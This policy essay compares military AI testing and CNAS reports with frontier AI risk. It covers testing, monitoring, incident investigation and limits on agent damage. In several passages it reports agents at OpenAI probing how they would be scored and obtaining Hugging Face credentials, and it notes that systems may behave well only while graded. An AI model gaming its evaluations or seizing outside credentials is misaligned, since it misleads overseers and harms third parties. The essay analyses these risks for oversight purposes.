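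The 2016 report covers hackers who might turn a military's weapons against it, but not people who might use AI to make other weapons. Danzig covered more of this subject. In the summary CNAS published in 2018, he grouped synthetic biology with AI and listed pathogens among the things another country might release by accident. His report also reproduces a checklist by Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The checklist includes the question of how long a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources in the early 2000s would need to turn a new technology into a weapon.

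Danzig had also co-written the CNAS study of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. CNAS therefore knew a good deal about terrorists with unconventional weapons, but it used little of that knowledge in its work on military AI. It combined the two subjects later, in work published in August 2024 on biological weapons, AI and new tools for editing and making DNA (CNAS 2024).

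Danzig's concern with accidents now looks better justified than the newer debate's focus on misuse. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that assessments of AI and biology have focused largely on people who intend harm, and should pay more attention to errors and laboratory accidents. AI may lead more people, most of them well-meaning, to attempt more ambitious experiments. The US intelligence agencies' latest threat assessment, quoted in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), also mentions the "unintentional release of pathogens".

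Cyberattack is only partly a gap, because CNAS authors often discussed attacks between states. A cyber weapon typically depends on a particular flaw in the enemy's software. The Breaking Defense article based partly on Danzig's work describes how a government may feel it has to use the weapon at once if it sees the enemy starting to repair that flaw. AI could make this pressure more frequent by helping defenders repair flaws faster. But CNAS authors hardly considered a commercial product that could carry out a cyberattack for an ordinary customer, or without anyone asking.

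Neither Scharre's 2016 report nor Danzig's summary discusses AI that speeds up AI research. The omission matters most for Danzig, who assumed that rivals soon copy whatever the leader invents. Suppose a leading developer is a year ahead, and its AI then lets it work twice as fast as its rival. After another year, it will have done two years' work while the rival has done one, so its lead will have doubled. Rivals might still steal the results or get similar help from their own AI. But if the lead did grow, the leader would have more time for testing, and might also be more tempted to use its advantage before losing it.

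The 2016 report also leaves out computing power as a point of control. A missile's targeting software can run on a small onboard computer, so a government trying to restrict such weapons had little reason to begin with chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, housed in large facilities that are much easier to find. CNAS took up this subject early, in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

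### Did military testing carry over?

Testing was the remedy CNAS authors recommended most often, so it might seem the likeliest military practice for AI companies to adopt. In CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin set out how the Pentagon should test AI and autonomous systems. He recommended that:

- contracts require suppliers to reveal which parts of a system use AI, so that testers don't miss "hidden AI";
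- operators work with developers early, when changes are cheapest;
- officials turn broad principles such as "equitability" into measures that a tester can check;
- testers and contractors share validated simulations instead of each building their own.

He also wanted the department to use a system's characteristics to decide whether it needs special attention, rather than rely on a definition of AI or on suppliers to report their own systems. A definition might include old, well-understood software and miss something new. Regulators of frontier models could use the same approach.

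Wallin recommended that testers keep revising their measures because good AI developers already do, which suggests that the military was learning from industry at least as much as industry was learning from the military. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also borrows the software industry's practice of testing in short, repeated cycles. The guidebook includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, and runtime assurance, in which a monitor tracks a system in use and can intervene if it leaves safe limits.

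AI companies use similar methods, but both groups could have taken them from computer security and engineering. The Pentagon also had reason to look outside the department for testing methods, because the National Security Commission on AI had concluded that AI needed "an entirely new type" of testing (quoted in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges*, 2023).

Military testers and AI laboratories usually try to answer different questions. A military tester asks whether a system will do a particular job in particular conditions. If a drone has to recognize five kinds of radar in four kinds of weather, with and without jamming, there are 40 combinations, and testing each one 100 times would take 4,000 trials. Nobody can list all the combinations for a general-purpose model, so laboratories test for the worst things it might do, such as breaking into computers, sometimes with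 its safeguards reduced. A good result shows that the testers didn't find a dangerous ability, but not that the model will do any particular job reliably.

Military testers can also usually assume that a system isn't trying to find out how they will score it. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents worked on finding out how they would be scored. A system that can detect a test, or influence its result, might behave well only while it is being graded, and running more trials won't solve that.

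Wallin suggested that the Pentagon adapt its test safety policies to uncrewed systems, partly because a crash wouldn't kill a crew. This is reasonable for a drone over an empty range. But the Hugging Face attack is a reason for more caution when testing AI agents, because outsiders who had not agreed to the test bore some of the risk.

The military approach fits better when armed forces want to use a commercial model for a specific purpose. *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, proposes that the Pentagon and the companies use statistical tests to approve models for particular missions, instead of declaring a model safe for government use in general. The Pentagon already approves weapons in much the same way.

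Commercial and military testers both face pressure to hurry. When CNAS launched Wallin's report, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had been the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned that fear of losing to China could lead to systems that fail in battle. He added that "the adversary always gets a vote", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

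In May, CNAS (2025) followed *Safe and Effective* with a report on the risks that arise when several autonomous systems interact in the same place. It came out a little over a year before the agents in OpenAI's test found one another. The report was about military systems, but its central point, that testing each system separately isn't enough, applies just as well to agents.

### Older tools for new agents

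Scharre can't fairly be blamed for not predicting all this in 2016. His examples of "intelligent" machines were Deep Blue and Watson, IBM systems that had won at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. No country had announced plans to build fully autonomous weapons, and defense officials had to decide what future drones could do if they lost contact. A long discussion of general AI would not have helped them much. The confident 2019 line about robot uprisings is harder to defend, because his 2016 footnote had been more careful.

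Some of the tools he and Danzig proposed, such as aggregate damage potential, may suit AI agents better than the weapons they had in mind. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which could take ten harmful actions an hour if something goes wrong. If the staff need two days to notice and stop them, the agents could take 480,000 harmful actions. An automatic shutdown within half an hour would reduce that to 5,000, and running only 100 agents as well would reduce it to 500. These numbers are invented, but a company could make a rough estimate before each large test because it knows how many agents it is starting and what they can reach.

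Scharre also compared a weapon that no longer obeys commands to a "mad guard dog", which causes trouble even if it bites nobody, because people have to stay away from it. Similarly, once agents had obtained some of Hugging Face's credentials, the company could no longer trust those credentials, whether or not the agents would use them again.

Accident investigation may be the most useful method to borrow. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) applies methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for both the unsafe act and the conditions that made it likely. At OpenAI those conditions included impossible tasks, rewards for exploiting the environment, reduced safeguards and an alert that staff had judged unimportant. Each might have been manageable alone, much as Perrow would have predicted.

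According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and the investigations could take weeks or months. Investigators would try to find out, for example, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior. A reader on LessWrong wanted them to have the access and independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The investigators at OpenAI had neither, since they came by invitation and the company decided what they could see.

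Such investigations might work between rivals. In December 2024, CNAS published a summary of a white paper from talks among American, Chinese and other experts, who were looking for common practices in testing military AI. They also considered civilian systems. Experts who can discuss how to test a weapon might also be able to agree on how to report accidents with AI agents, since those reports would reveal fewer military secrets.

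Matheny's checklist needs almost no changes. He wrote it for government research managers to answer before they launched a program, and an AI company could answer the same questions before it trained a model. Besides the one about terrorists, the questions cover whether a program could develop defenses before or alongside the means of attack, how to make the technology harder to steal and mass-produce, how foreign intelligence might misinterpret the work, and whether the people in charge would regret having developed the technology if someone leaked, stole or copied it.
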